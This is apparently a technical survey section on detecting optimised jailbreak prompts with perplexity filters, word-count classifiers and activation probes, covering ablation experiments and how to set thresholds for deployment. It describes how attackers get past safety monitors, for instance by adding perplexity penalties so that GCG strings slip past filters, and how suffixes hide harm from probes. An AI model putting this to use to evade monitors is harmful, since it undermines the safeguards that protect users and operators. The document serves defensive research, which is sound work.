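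In a short text, one odd token can dominate its perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good". Changing "good" to "bad" raises the perplexity to 237, while the typo "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Kervadec and colleagues measured the perplexity of the templates in their AutoPrompt experiment. The brackets show the range for the middle 95% of templates.

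| Model | Human templates | AutoPrompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 600 (100 to 1,900) | 40,900 (16,000 to 95,000) |
| OPT-1.3b | 400 (40 to 1,480) | 30,300 (2,000 to 911,300) |

These models have a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give a perplexity of 50,265. AutoPrompt's templates have an average perplexity not far below that.

The perplexity ranges for human and AutoPrompt templates do not overlap on either model. With a cut-off of 5,000 on OPT-350m, or 1,700 on OPT-1.3b, perplexity alone would classify roughly 97% of the templates correctly, so a probe could do only slightly better. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the cut-offs were chosen after seeing the data. Each template's perplexity is also an average over many subjects, and the perplexities of single prompts would overlap more.

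### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags a prompt if its perplexity is above a cut-off. The simplest kind computes one value for the whole prompt, so a long readable request can hide a short optimised string. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten optimised tokens have a perplexity of 20,000. Because perplexity averages logarithms, the whole prompt has an unremarkable perplexity of 20 × 1,000^0.1, or about 40.

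A windowed filter divides the prompt into stretches of, say, ten tokens and takes the highest value among them as the prompt's score. The score is 20,000 if one window covers exactly the optimised tokens, but about 630 if they are split across two windows, with five in each.

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so that harmful content alone would not trigger the filter. When they added 20-token GCG strings to the requests, the windowed filter flagged every attack across five models, and the whole-prompt filter missed only about 1% on one model. The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed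 filter flagged 9%.

Jain and colleagues then added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. At the highest penalty they considered workable, almost all the attacks got past the whole-prompt filter and about a fifth got past the windowed one, but the optimised strings had lost most of their effect. Shortening the strings from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

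Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that a cut-off on perplexity alone flagged too many ordinary prompts. They solved this by training a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier detected most of the attacks in their test set. A similar classifier might do very well on the evil twins, which sometimes differ from their natural partners in length as well as perplexity.

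### Newer attacks and better filters

The 2023 results depended on attacks that produced gibberish, but newer attacks often produce readable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests on malicious instructions placed in material a model retrieves, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but not against one that produces readable text.

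In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) deliberately made the filter's task hard. They collected 1,012 jailbreaks from five families of attack, including 200 from GCG, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexities as three of the more fluent families. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. On six models, whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51, as intended. The best windowed filter for each model still scored between 0.77 and 0.91.

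Alshaalan and Rodrigues' own detector keeps a running total instead of using fixed windows:

1. At each token, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.
2. It subtracts a typical value and divides by a typical spread, both taken from the operator's fixed instructions at the start of the conversation.
3. It adds the result to the total, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero.
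4. It flags the prompt if the total passes a cut-off.

If the adjusted values are 1, −2, 1.5, 2 and 1, the running total is 1, 0, 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A brief rise soon disappears from the total, while a sustained one builds up. This detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 on the six models.

Using a running total mattered more than using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of −ln P, the quantity that perplexity averages, reached an AUROC of 0.92. A running total of entropy reached 0.88, and the highest single value of −ln P in the prompt reached 0.78. Comparing a probe only with a basic perplexity filter could therefore make the probe look better than it is. But the running total's advantage may not extend to new attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues held back one attack family at a time while setting the cut-off, the entropy detector did no better than windowed perplexity.

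Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, and uses n-gram perplexity instead. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model estimates probabilities by counting these runs in a large collection of text. A single n-gram model would measure evil twins made on 17 models by the same standard.

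The choice of model can affect accuracy too. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity to detect machine-written text rather than adversarial prompts. Replacing GPT-Neo with the older GPT-2 raised its false-positive rate by about 6 percentage points and made it less reliable on languages other than English.

### A filter and a probe on the same attacks

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tested a perplexity filter and a linear probe on the same jailbreaks. They mainly study SALO, a larger detector that uses activations from several layers and every token position. They trained on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after removing the jailbreaks. They set each detector's cut-off to give a false-alarm rate of 10% on XSTest, a test set that includes safe requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

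The table shows the percentage of prompts that each detector flagged. AutoDAN here is a method that evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

| Prompts | Detector | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Perplexity filter | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Plain harmful requests | Linear probe | 99.0 | 98.7 | 93.4 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
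| GCG | Linear probe | 82.9 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
| AutoDAN | Perplexity filter | 32.8 | 0 | 67.2 |
| AutoDAN | Linear probe | 99.2 | 32.0 | 98.8 |

The filter, which uses a simple text statistic, was the best detector Hu and colleagues tried on GCG's gibberish prompts. It beat the probe by 17 to 36 percentage points and also beat SALO, which flagged 85% to 97% of these prompts.

But their probe learned to detect harmful requests, not optimised ones. It flagged nearly all the plain harmful requests, which would be false alarms for a detector of optimisation. The GCG strings also seem to interfere with signs of harm at the end of the prompt. Another detector from Hu and colleagues, which measures how far the last token's activations lie along a line from harmless to harmful prompts, flagged less than 1% of GCG prompts on both Qwen and Llama. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) likewise found that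 last-token probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts missed many jailbreaks.

A probe trained on optimised prompts could do much better, because it would learn to detect the string that disrupts the signs of harm. But a filter flagged every GCG prompt, so on this attack the probe could improve on the filter only by raising fewer false alarms.

### Word counts and harmful prompts

A Naive Bayes classifier can classify text without a language model. It counts how often each n-gram (a run of n words) occurs in each class of training examples. For a new text, it combines these frequencies as if the n-grams were independent and picks the more probable class. If "bomb" is one word in 1,000 in harmful prompts and one in 100,000 in harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 100.

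In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues compared probes for harmful prompts with naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of single words and word pairs. They paired each of several harmful datasets with a harmless one and trained the probes on the last token's activations in the final layer. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were always more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

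The failure on HarmBench described earlier was typical. Wang and colleagues trained the probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one of two harmful datasets, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters:

| Test set | Content | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | Both | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0% to 30.5% |
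| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |

The probes labelled most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. The results were similar with an earlier layer, or with a base model instead of an instruction-tuned one.

The rewritten prompts described earlier were harmless but kept their original sentence structure, and the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of them as harmless. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the original type of classifier. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% after GPT-4o rephrased the prompts, so the probes had evidently learned typical phrasings. Particular words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe requests.

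When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore recognise harm, but the probes had learned to detect something easier than harmfulness.

The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that narrow training data caused much of the failure. Their probe flagged 99.0% of plain AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B and 93.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, although they trained it on other datasets. On the same two models, the best probes from Wang and colleagues identified 12.1% and 41.7%. The comparison is rough because the two groups also set their cut-offs differently, but it shows that a linear probe can transfer to a new dataset.

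### What carries over to optimised prompts

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes detect harm, using prompts that did not need to be optimised, so their results cannot show that a probe for optimised prompts would fail. However, they found that high accuracy on familiar datasets is weak evidence of what a probe has learned, and this holds whatever the label. The evil-twin probes also need to be compared with word counts and tested on unfamiliar data.

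The poor results on new datasets also strengthen the earlier concern that a probe trained only on GCG strings could learn habits of GCG.

The rewriting experiment applies less directly to detecting optimised prompts, because replacing "bomb" with "bread" changes whether a request is harmful but not whether a search produced the prompt. The test with shuffled optimised prompts is a closer equivalent.

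A detector of harmful prompts that relies on phrasing will often be wrong, because harm depends on meaning. Gibberish, however, is a reasonable sign that a prompt is optimised, at least while attackers use methods like GCG, so a probe for optimised prompts may be quite accurate even if it relies on rare tokens. The objection to such a probe is that counting rare tokens would be simpler.

Naive Bayes might detect optimised prompts less well than harmful ones. Harmful prompts share words, whereas optimised prompts draw on so much of the vocabulary that many of their tokens, and nearly all their token pairs, will not appear in the training set. Using the average frequency of a prompt's tokens in ordinary text avoids this problem. Sequences of characters could also help, because mid-word capitals and mixed alphabets recur even when the tokens do not.

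### The case for the probe

A probe needs much less computation than a separate guard model, which has to process the whole prompt again. The probe adds only a weighted sum of activations that the model computes anyway. In *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), a harm detector built from internal activations outperformed leading open guard models despite having 250 times fewer trainable parameters. It also did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is further evidence that the failures in *False Sense of Security* are not inevitable.

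A probe's computational advantage over a perplexity filter is much smaller, because the model can also supply the probabilities that perplexity requires. Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector uses only values the model computes in its normal run, and according to the Gemini report, a perplexity filter might need no extra computation if engineers implement it properly. A probe on an early layer can still produce a result sooner, since perplexity requires the model's final output at every token.

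A better argument, supported by good evidence, is that fluent optimised prompts can escape perplexity filters. The filter missed every AutoDAN prompt on Mistral and two thirds of them on Qwen. Whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance on the matched prompts.

There is much less evidence that a probe for optimisation would catch the prompts that filters miss. Hu and colleagues' probe flagged about 99% of AutoDAN prompts on two models, but those prompts make harmful requests and the probe had learned to detect harm. There is no reason to expect it to flag a fluent optimised prompt with a harmless purpose. Even for jailbreaks, its detection rate varied between models and was 32% on Mistral.

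A probe could in effect be a perplexity filter. The grammaticality experiments showed that last-token activations contain information about a text's average log-probability, which is perplexity on another scale. A linear probe trained to separate natural prompts from gibberish could easily use this information, and it would then fail on the same fluent prompts as a perplexity filter.

### A fair comparison

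To measure what a probe adds, a researcher has to give the text statistics the same training prompts and then combine them with the probe:

1. Split the prompts into training and test sets as described earlier, and also hold back at least one search method for testing.
2. Compute each prompt's length, average token frequency, whole-prompt and windowed perplexity, and running total of −ln P. Add Naive Bayes scores for the whole prompt and its final token.
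3. Train one logistic regression on these statistics.
4. Train the probe on the activations from the same training prompts.
5. Train a third classifier on the text statistics and the probe's score together.
6. Set all three to the same rate of false alarms on a separate set of natural prompts, and compare them on the test set.

In step 5, the scores for the training prompts should come from cross-validation, so that no prompt is scored by a probe trained on it. Otherwise an overfitted probe will look more reliable than it is, and the third classifier will give its scores too much weight. The same applies to the Naive Bayes scores in steps 3 and 5.

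The difference between the first classifier and the third shows what the probe adds. Suppose that adding the probe's score corrects 30 mistakes on 1,000 test prompts and introduces ten new ones. Accuracy rises by only two percentage points, but the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 40 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

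The perplexity filter and the probe in Hu and colleagues' experiment complement each other well, but flagging every prompt that either one flags would be a mistake without adjusting the cut-offs. Each has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so together they could wrongly flag up to 20% of the harmless prompts.

On ordinary evil twins, the text statistics may already be close to 100% accurate, which would leave the probe little room to improve on them. A harder test needs natural and optimised prompts with similar perplexities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched perplexities by choosing unusual natural prompts, many from a multilingual set of questions, but their attacks were fluent. It would be hard to find enough natural text as improbable as GCG's gibberish.

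The researcher can instead add a perplexity penalty to the search to make the optimised prompts more fluent, and keep only those that still imitate their natural partners well. The researcher can then match the natural prompts to them on perplexity, token frequency and length. If a probe still separates the two classes, it is detecting something that these statistics do not capture. If its accuracy falls to about 50%, its success on ordinary evil twins probably came from differences that a text detector could also have used.

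## Whether the detected features drive the model's output

A probe can show that some activations differ between natural and optimised prompts, but the model's later layers may not use that difference. To test whether they do, researchers change the activations partway through the model's computation and measure how much the output changes.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found information that a probe could read but the model did not need. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, to tell whether a word began a phrase. The probe was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted the direction that the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing. After the deletions, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose from 94.0% to 94.2%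 when those words were visible in its input, and fell by less than one percentage point when they were hidden.

Deleting the directions that encode parts of speech, by contrast, reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. Across six such properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from deletion.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found a similar split in small models trained to close nested brackets. A probe could partly recover the nesting depth, but removing this information did not affect accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points.

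### Zeroing the top-ranked activations

Melamed and colleagues ran an ablation test on the activations that separate natural prompts from evil twins. They expected it to affect the twins more, because earlier work had found that changing a token usually disrupts an optimised prompt more than a natural one. The test works like this:

1. Choose the activations at one layer that rank highest by mean difference.
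2. Run the model on a prompt and list its ten most probable next tokens.
3. Run it again with the chosen activations set to zero, and make a new list.
4. Count the tokens that appear in both lists.
5. Repeat the test with randomly chosen activations.

If seven tokens appear in both lists, the overlap is 70%. A lower overlap means that the ablation changed the prediction more.

Zeroing the top-ranked activations changed the predictions much more than zeroing random ones. But in most layers of each model, the effect was hardly larger for optimised prompts than for natural ones. This contradicted the hypothesis that optimised prompts would also be more sensitive to changes inside the model.

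In some models, zeroing the top-ranked activations changed the output more in the first and last layers than in the others. Melamed and colleagues also write that ablations in later layers seem to affect optimised prompts more strongly, which is hard to reconcile with their overall conclusion that ablation affects the two kinds of prompt about equally. They show the results only in plots, so the size of any late-layer difference is unclear.

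The exceptions may have little to do with optimised prompts. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed layers from models reading ordinary text. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions, while removing a middle layer did far less harm. Some models were also sensitive to removing the last layer. Later layers can sometimes make up for damage in the middle of a network, but there are none after the last layer.

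Overlap is also a fairly crude measure. A token could fall from a probability of 90% to 5% and still be among the top ten. If many tokens are about equally probable, a tiny change can alter which ones are in the top ten. Measuring the KL divergence between the predictions before and after zeroing would avoid both problems. The test also covers only the next token, whereas the search matched evil twins to natural prompts over whole continuations.

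### Why the top-ranked activations matter

The contrast with random activations suggests that the model uses the features the probe detects, but the top-ranked activations may matter for nearly all text, for reasons unrelated to the difference between the classes.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen et al., 2025) studied last-layer activations that are extremely large for most inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of these outliers among its 5,120 last-layer activations. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text from 43.0% to 34.3%, because they help to predict common words such as "the", as outliers do in most of the eight models studied. Zeroing the same number of random activations changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. Only OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost almost no accuracy without their outliers.

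Mean-difference ranking favours activations that vary a lot, so it could easily pick some of these outliers. Zeroing them would then disrupt both natural and optimised prompts, as Melamed and colleagues found. A better baseline, which the evil-twin experiment lacks, would use random activations of similar size and variance. *Refit the Probe* includes a similar control that removes random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction. The model lost at most 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy, so variance alone did not explain the damage in those experiments.

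### What zeroing removes and what it leaves

Zeroing an activation changes it by much more than the difference between natural and optimised prompts. If an activation averages 50 for natural prompts and 60 for optimised ones, zeroing it shifts those averages by 50 and 60, though they differ by only 10. The damage to the model's output mostly reflects how much the output depends on the activation being near its usual value.

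In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two effects of ablating a model component: deletion, which removes information about the input, and "spoofing", which inserts a value that misleads later layers. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on parts of GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, using the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero. Most of these components' apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from spoofing.

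Replacing each activation with its average is a simple improvement, although in the same test the average did three times as much damage as the best constant for the median component. Researchers can also use the activation's value from another input, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes as probably the most principled choice because the replacement values occur naturally.

Evil twins suit this method well. A researcher could copy the top-ranked activations from a natural prompt into the model's run on its twin. If the twin's output stayed the same, the difference in those activations would not be necessary for that output. If the output changed a lot, but did not when the activations were copied from another twin with similar values, the difference would probably affect the output.

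Zeroing can also remove too little. Suppose a model stores the same fact in two activations and a probe reads only one. Zeroing that one disables the probe, but the model can still use the other. In *Refit the Probe*, deleting a probe's direction left the information available to a newly trained probe in every case tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that identify a text's language. After ablation, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% at certain layers of three models, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7%.

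Removing a feature more thoroughly can reverse the conclusion about whether it drives the output. On two of the three symbolic tasks in *Refit the Probe*, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion, the method that Elazar and colleagues used, removed 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. Random deletions of the same size removed less than 4%. The models were small, but the same caution applies to the evil-twin test. Similar damage to both classes after zeroing a few activations does not rule out that optimised prompts depend more on a larger set.

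Melamed and colleagues do not specify whether they zeroed activations only at the last token or at every token. If they zeroed them only at the last token, later attention layers could bring back information from earlier tokens. Training a new probe after the ablation, at the same layer and at later ones, would show whether the difference between the classes had survived.

### Comparing predictions layer by layer

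The ablation test changes the model's computation. Melamed and colleagues also tracked how natural prompts and their twins arrive at similar outputs without changing anything. They took the last token's vector after each layer and converted it into a prediction, as if the model ended there:

P(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and norm is the scaling the model normally applies after its last layer. The matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. Melamed and colleagues then computed the KL divergence between the two predictions for each pair.

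In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, the natural prompt might give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some layer, and its twin 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a pair start out similar, gradually diverge through the middle layers, and then converge sharply in the last few. In base models, the predictions tend to diverge more in the early layers and then converge similarly at the end.

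The early similarity may not mean much. Lad and colleagues found that early layers make very little progress towards the final prediction, so two prompts can have similar early predictions just because neither prediction contains much information yet.

The chat format could explain why base and instruction-tuned models differ at the start. Melamed and colleagues do not say whether they used the standard chat format, but if they did, every prompt to an instruction-tuned model would end in the same tokens, and the last vectors in a pair would start out identical. In base models the last tokens often differ, as in the Pythia pairs. Comparing the same model with and without the chat format would test this explanation.

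The pairs converge at the end partly because Melamed and colleagues chose the prompts with a search and a filter that both favoured twins with similar outputs. The layer at which a pair converges is more informative, because neither the search nor the filter controls it. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the later layers are crucial for bringing the two outputs together. This is plausible, but the logit lens decodes every layer with a matrix trained for the last one, so a middle layer might already represent the same next token for both prompts in a form that this matrix cannot decode.

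### Different activations, similar outputs

A probe can easily separate activation vectors that lead a model to nearly the same prediction. Suppose a model has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and predicts one of two next tokens. The probability of the first token is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = x₁ + 0.02x₂. If a natural prompt gives (1, −3), s is 0.94 and the probability is 72%. If its twin gives (1, 3), s is 1.06 and the probability is 74%. A probe that uses x₂ can separate the two prompts perfectly, although x₂ hardly affects the prediction.

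*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always give different last-token vectors, and that training preserves this property. A classifier therefore nearly always has some difference to find. The proof does not explain why one linear boundary works for many pairs at once. That requires the optimised prompts to differ from the natural ones in a consistent way.

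Another possibility is that the model uses the difference in middle layers and then cancels it out. Two prompts can lead to the same answer through different intermediate steps, just as 7 + 5 and 3 × 4 both give 12. The layer-by-layer divergence is consistent with this explanation, but also with later layers mostly ignoring the difference.

### A separate pathway for unnatural prompts?

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the intermediate steps differ, and that language models have accidentally developed "a distinct pathway to process unnatural language". Their main evidence is that active feed-forward units overlap less between types of prompt (13% to 26%) than within a type (33% to 66%).

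These percentages make the separation look greater than it is, because they divide the shared units by all the units that either template activates. If two templates activate equally many units, an overlap of 26% means that each shares about 41% of its active units with the other. An overlap of 13% means that each shares about 23%, so even the least similar types share a fair number of active units.

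Differences in wording may explain some of the gap. Human templates for the same task are often close paraphrases. Among templates of the same type, human or AutoPrompt, those with more similar inputs also activated more of the same units, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.89. Human and AutoPrompt templates use very different tokens, so one would expect low overlap between them even without a special pathway. But wording is probably not the whole explanation, because when Kervadec and colleagues compared templates across the two types, the correlation between input similarity and unit overlap was only 0.21 to 0.24.

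Human templates that activated similar units usually gave similar answers, with correlations between the two kinds of similarity of 0.66 in OPT-350m and 0.60 in OPT-1.3b. Between human and AutoPrompt templates, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.13, so a model can evidently reach the same answer with quite different sets of active units.

Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as typical of one type of prompt if it was among the 20% of units that this type activated most often and the 20% that each other type activated least often. The unit also had to be in the top quarter by gradient, meaning that a small change in its value would have a relatively large effect on the model's top prediction. In OPT-350m, the units typical of AutoPrompt responded to numbers, programming terms and strings of symbols such as `(&`. Those typical of directly optimised vectors responded almost entirely to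 code, punctuation and non-Latin characters. The units typical of AutoPrompt were active across many tasks, so Kervadec and colleagues think the model may use them for unnatural input in general.

They did not ablate these units, and a large gradient is weak evidence that ablating a unit would change the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4% of its answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both by gradient and in a truth probe changed 12.1%, and removing random ones changed 0.8%. The experiment covers only one layer of one model.

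The evil-twin ablations count against a strong version of the pathway hypothesis. If optimised prompts depended on their own pathway, zeroing the activations that distinguish them should harm them more than it harms natural prompts, but in most layers it hardly did.

But the test could have missed a separate pathway. If Melamed and colleagues ranked activations by the absolute size of the difference, the top group could include some used mainly for natural prompts and others mainly for optimised ones. Zeroing the group would then harm both classes about equally, even if each had its own pathway. Melamed and colleagues also ablated the residual stream, where many units add their outputs together, while Kervadec and colleagues examined the units themselves. The two studies also used different models, and Kervadec and colleagues used AutoPrompt instead of GCG.

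*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* traces GCG attacks on text classifiers to a sparse set of feed-forward units, so such attacks could depend on particular units.

Current evidence indicates that natural and optimised prompts produce different patterns of activation, but nobody has shown that optimised prompts depend on a separate pathway. A direct test would ablate two groups of feed-forward units, one more active for natural prompts and one more active for their optimised counterparts (evil twins). If the pathways are separate, ablating each group should mainly impair the model's output on the prompts for which that group is more active. Researchers would need to replace the units' values with averages instead of zeros and include random units of similar size as a control. Testing random and shuffled prompts as well would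 show whether any separate pathway is specific to optimised prompts or handles unusual text in general.

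## Using a probe to screen real prompts

A detector can be useful even if the model doesn't use the activations the detector reads, as long as those activations differ between attackers' prompts and everyone else's. Melamed and colleagues propose running such a detector at an intermediate layer to flag optimised jailbreaks before the model has finished processing them.

Stopping at an intermediate layer saves little computation, because the model skips its later layers only for the few prompts that the company blocks. The main benefit is that the alert comes before the model starts its answer.

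The evil-twin experiment leaves at least four parts of this proposal untested:

- An evil twin replaces a whole harmless prompt, whereas a GCG jailbreak usually adds an optimised string to a readable harmful request.
- The largest models in the experiment have 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.
- All the optimised prompts came from GCG, not from more fluent methods such as FLRT and the gradient-based AutoDAN. (This AutoDAN shares its name with the genetic method that Hu and colleagues tested.)
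- Each model read prompts optimised for that same model. An attacker can also optimise a prompt on an open model and use it on another, where its activations may look different.

### Optimised strings attached to readable requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, come close to testing the first point. They attached one ready-made optimised suffix to 100 harmful requests and measured the percentage that each of several detectors blocked. They set the thresholds of the three detectors below so that each would block 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions.

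| Detector | Vicuna-7B, plain requests | Vicuna-7B, with suffix | Llama-2-7B, plain requests | Llama-2-7B, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed likelihood filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Harm probe, middle layer | 89 | 22 | 94 | 93 |
| Harm probe, early layer | 21 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

The likelihood filter, which works much like a windowed perplexity filter, caught every suffix. The probes had learned to detect harm. On Vicuna, the suffix hid most of the harm from the middle-layer probe, but on Llama-2 it hid almost none. The early-layer probe missed every prompt with a suffix. On Vicuna, it also separated two sets of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to detect topics. Screens placed early in the network are worth checking for the same problem.

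Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GCG. Melamed and colleagues propose training a probe on the optimised strings themselves, which neither group did. A good test of such a probe would use a harmful request and a harmless one, each with and without an optimised string. The probe should flag only the two prompts that contain the string. If it also flags the plain harmful request, it is partly detecting harm.

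### Steps for testing a screen

A company could test a probe as follows:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate, based on how many flags the company can afford to check and what happens to a person whose prompt is flagged.
2. Run the probe on a large sample of ordinary traffic, and set the threshold so that it flags that share of the sample.
3. Keep the threshold fixed, and test the probe on attack methods and source datasets that were not in its training data.
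4. Report the detection rate for each type of attack and the false-alarm rate for each type of harmless text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after every update to the model, and retrain the probe if the results have become worse.

### Base rates

The false-alarm rate matters a lot because optimised prompts are probably rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is optimised, and a probe detects 95% of optimised prompts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million prompts, the probe would correctly flag 95 of the 100 optimised ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

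In general, if π is the share of prompts that are optimised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With a detection rate of 95%, the formula gives these results:

| Optimised prompts | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
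| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |

Catching more of the optimised prompts barely raises the share of flags that are correct. In the first example, catching all 100 would raise it only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms raises it far more, but using a stricter threshold to do this also means missing more attacks.

An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can make a detector look more practical than it is. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves of the same width and the AUROC is 0.99. The detector then catches 83% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 33% at a rate of 0.01%.

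### Setting the threshold

A logistic regression's usual cut-off of p = 0.5 is too low for screening real prompts. If half the training prompts were optimised, p estimates the probability that a prompt is optimised when half of all prompts are. If one in 10,000 real prompts is optimised, a prompt with p = 0.5 has about a 0.01% chance of being optimised. Even if the probe's estimates are accurate, p has to reach 0.9999 before a prompt is as likely to be optimised as not.

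It is safer to set the threshold by ranking the scores of ordinary prompts. With 100,000 prompts, the threshold is the 100th-highest score for a target of 0.1% and the tenth-highest for a target of 0.01%. But if one prompt in 10,000 is optimised, the sample contains about ten of them, and they may have the ten highest scores. The 0.01% threshold would then be too high, and the probe would miss other attacks. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring prompts and remove any attacks before setting the threshold.

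Confirming a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a probe flags none of n harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Melamed and colleagues started with 1,200 natural prompts for each open model, so a probe that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.25%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless prompts with none flagged.

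*SITO* (2026), for example, evaluated a commercial text-safety filter. In three categories, the filter flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English texts, but the data could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, at which only one flag in five would be correct.

A threshold set on one kind of text may fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark and 15% of another set, made to test whether models refuse too much. Both sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so these rates overstate the problem for everyday traffic. They are still a good reason to set the threshold on traffic from the service that will use the probe.

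Google DeepMind set the threshold differently for its probes, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, it chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. In this average, the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks and 25 times as much as the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. This method requires the company to state how bad it considers each kind of mistake, but it does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

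### Harmless text that may look optimised

A probe that relies on rare tokens, odd endings or missing grammar could wrongly flag computer code, encoded data, less common languages and text with many typing errors. Melamed and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for any of these. The available rates come from detectors built for other purposes, so they are only a rough guide.

The Gemini researchers set their probes' thresholds using ordinary non-coding prompts, then tested the probes on ordinary coding prompts. The linear probe that averages over all tokens flagged 1.05% of the coding prompts, and the best probe flagged 0.1%. Those probes could mistake code for a cyberattack because the subjects are close. A probe for optimised prompts might also flag code if it relied on units that respond to programming terms, as some units in the AutoPrompt experiment did.

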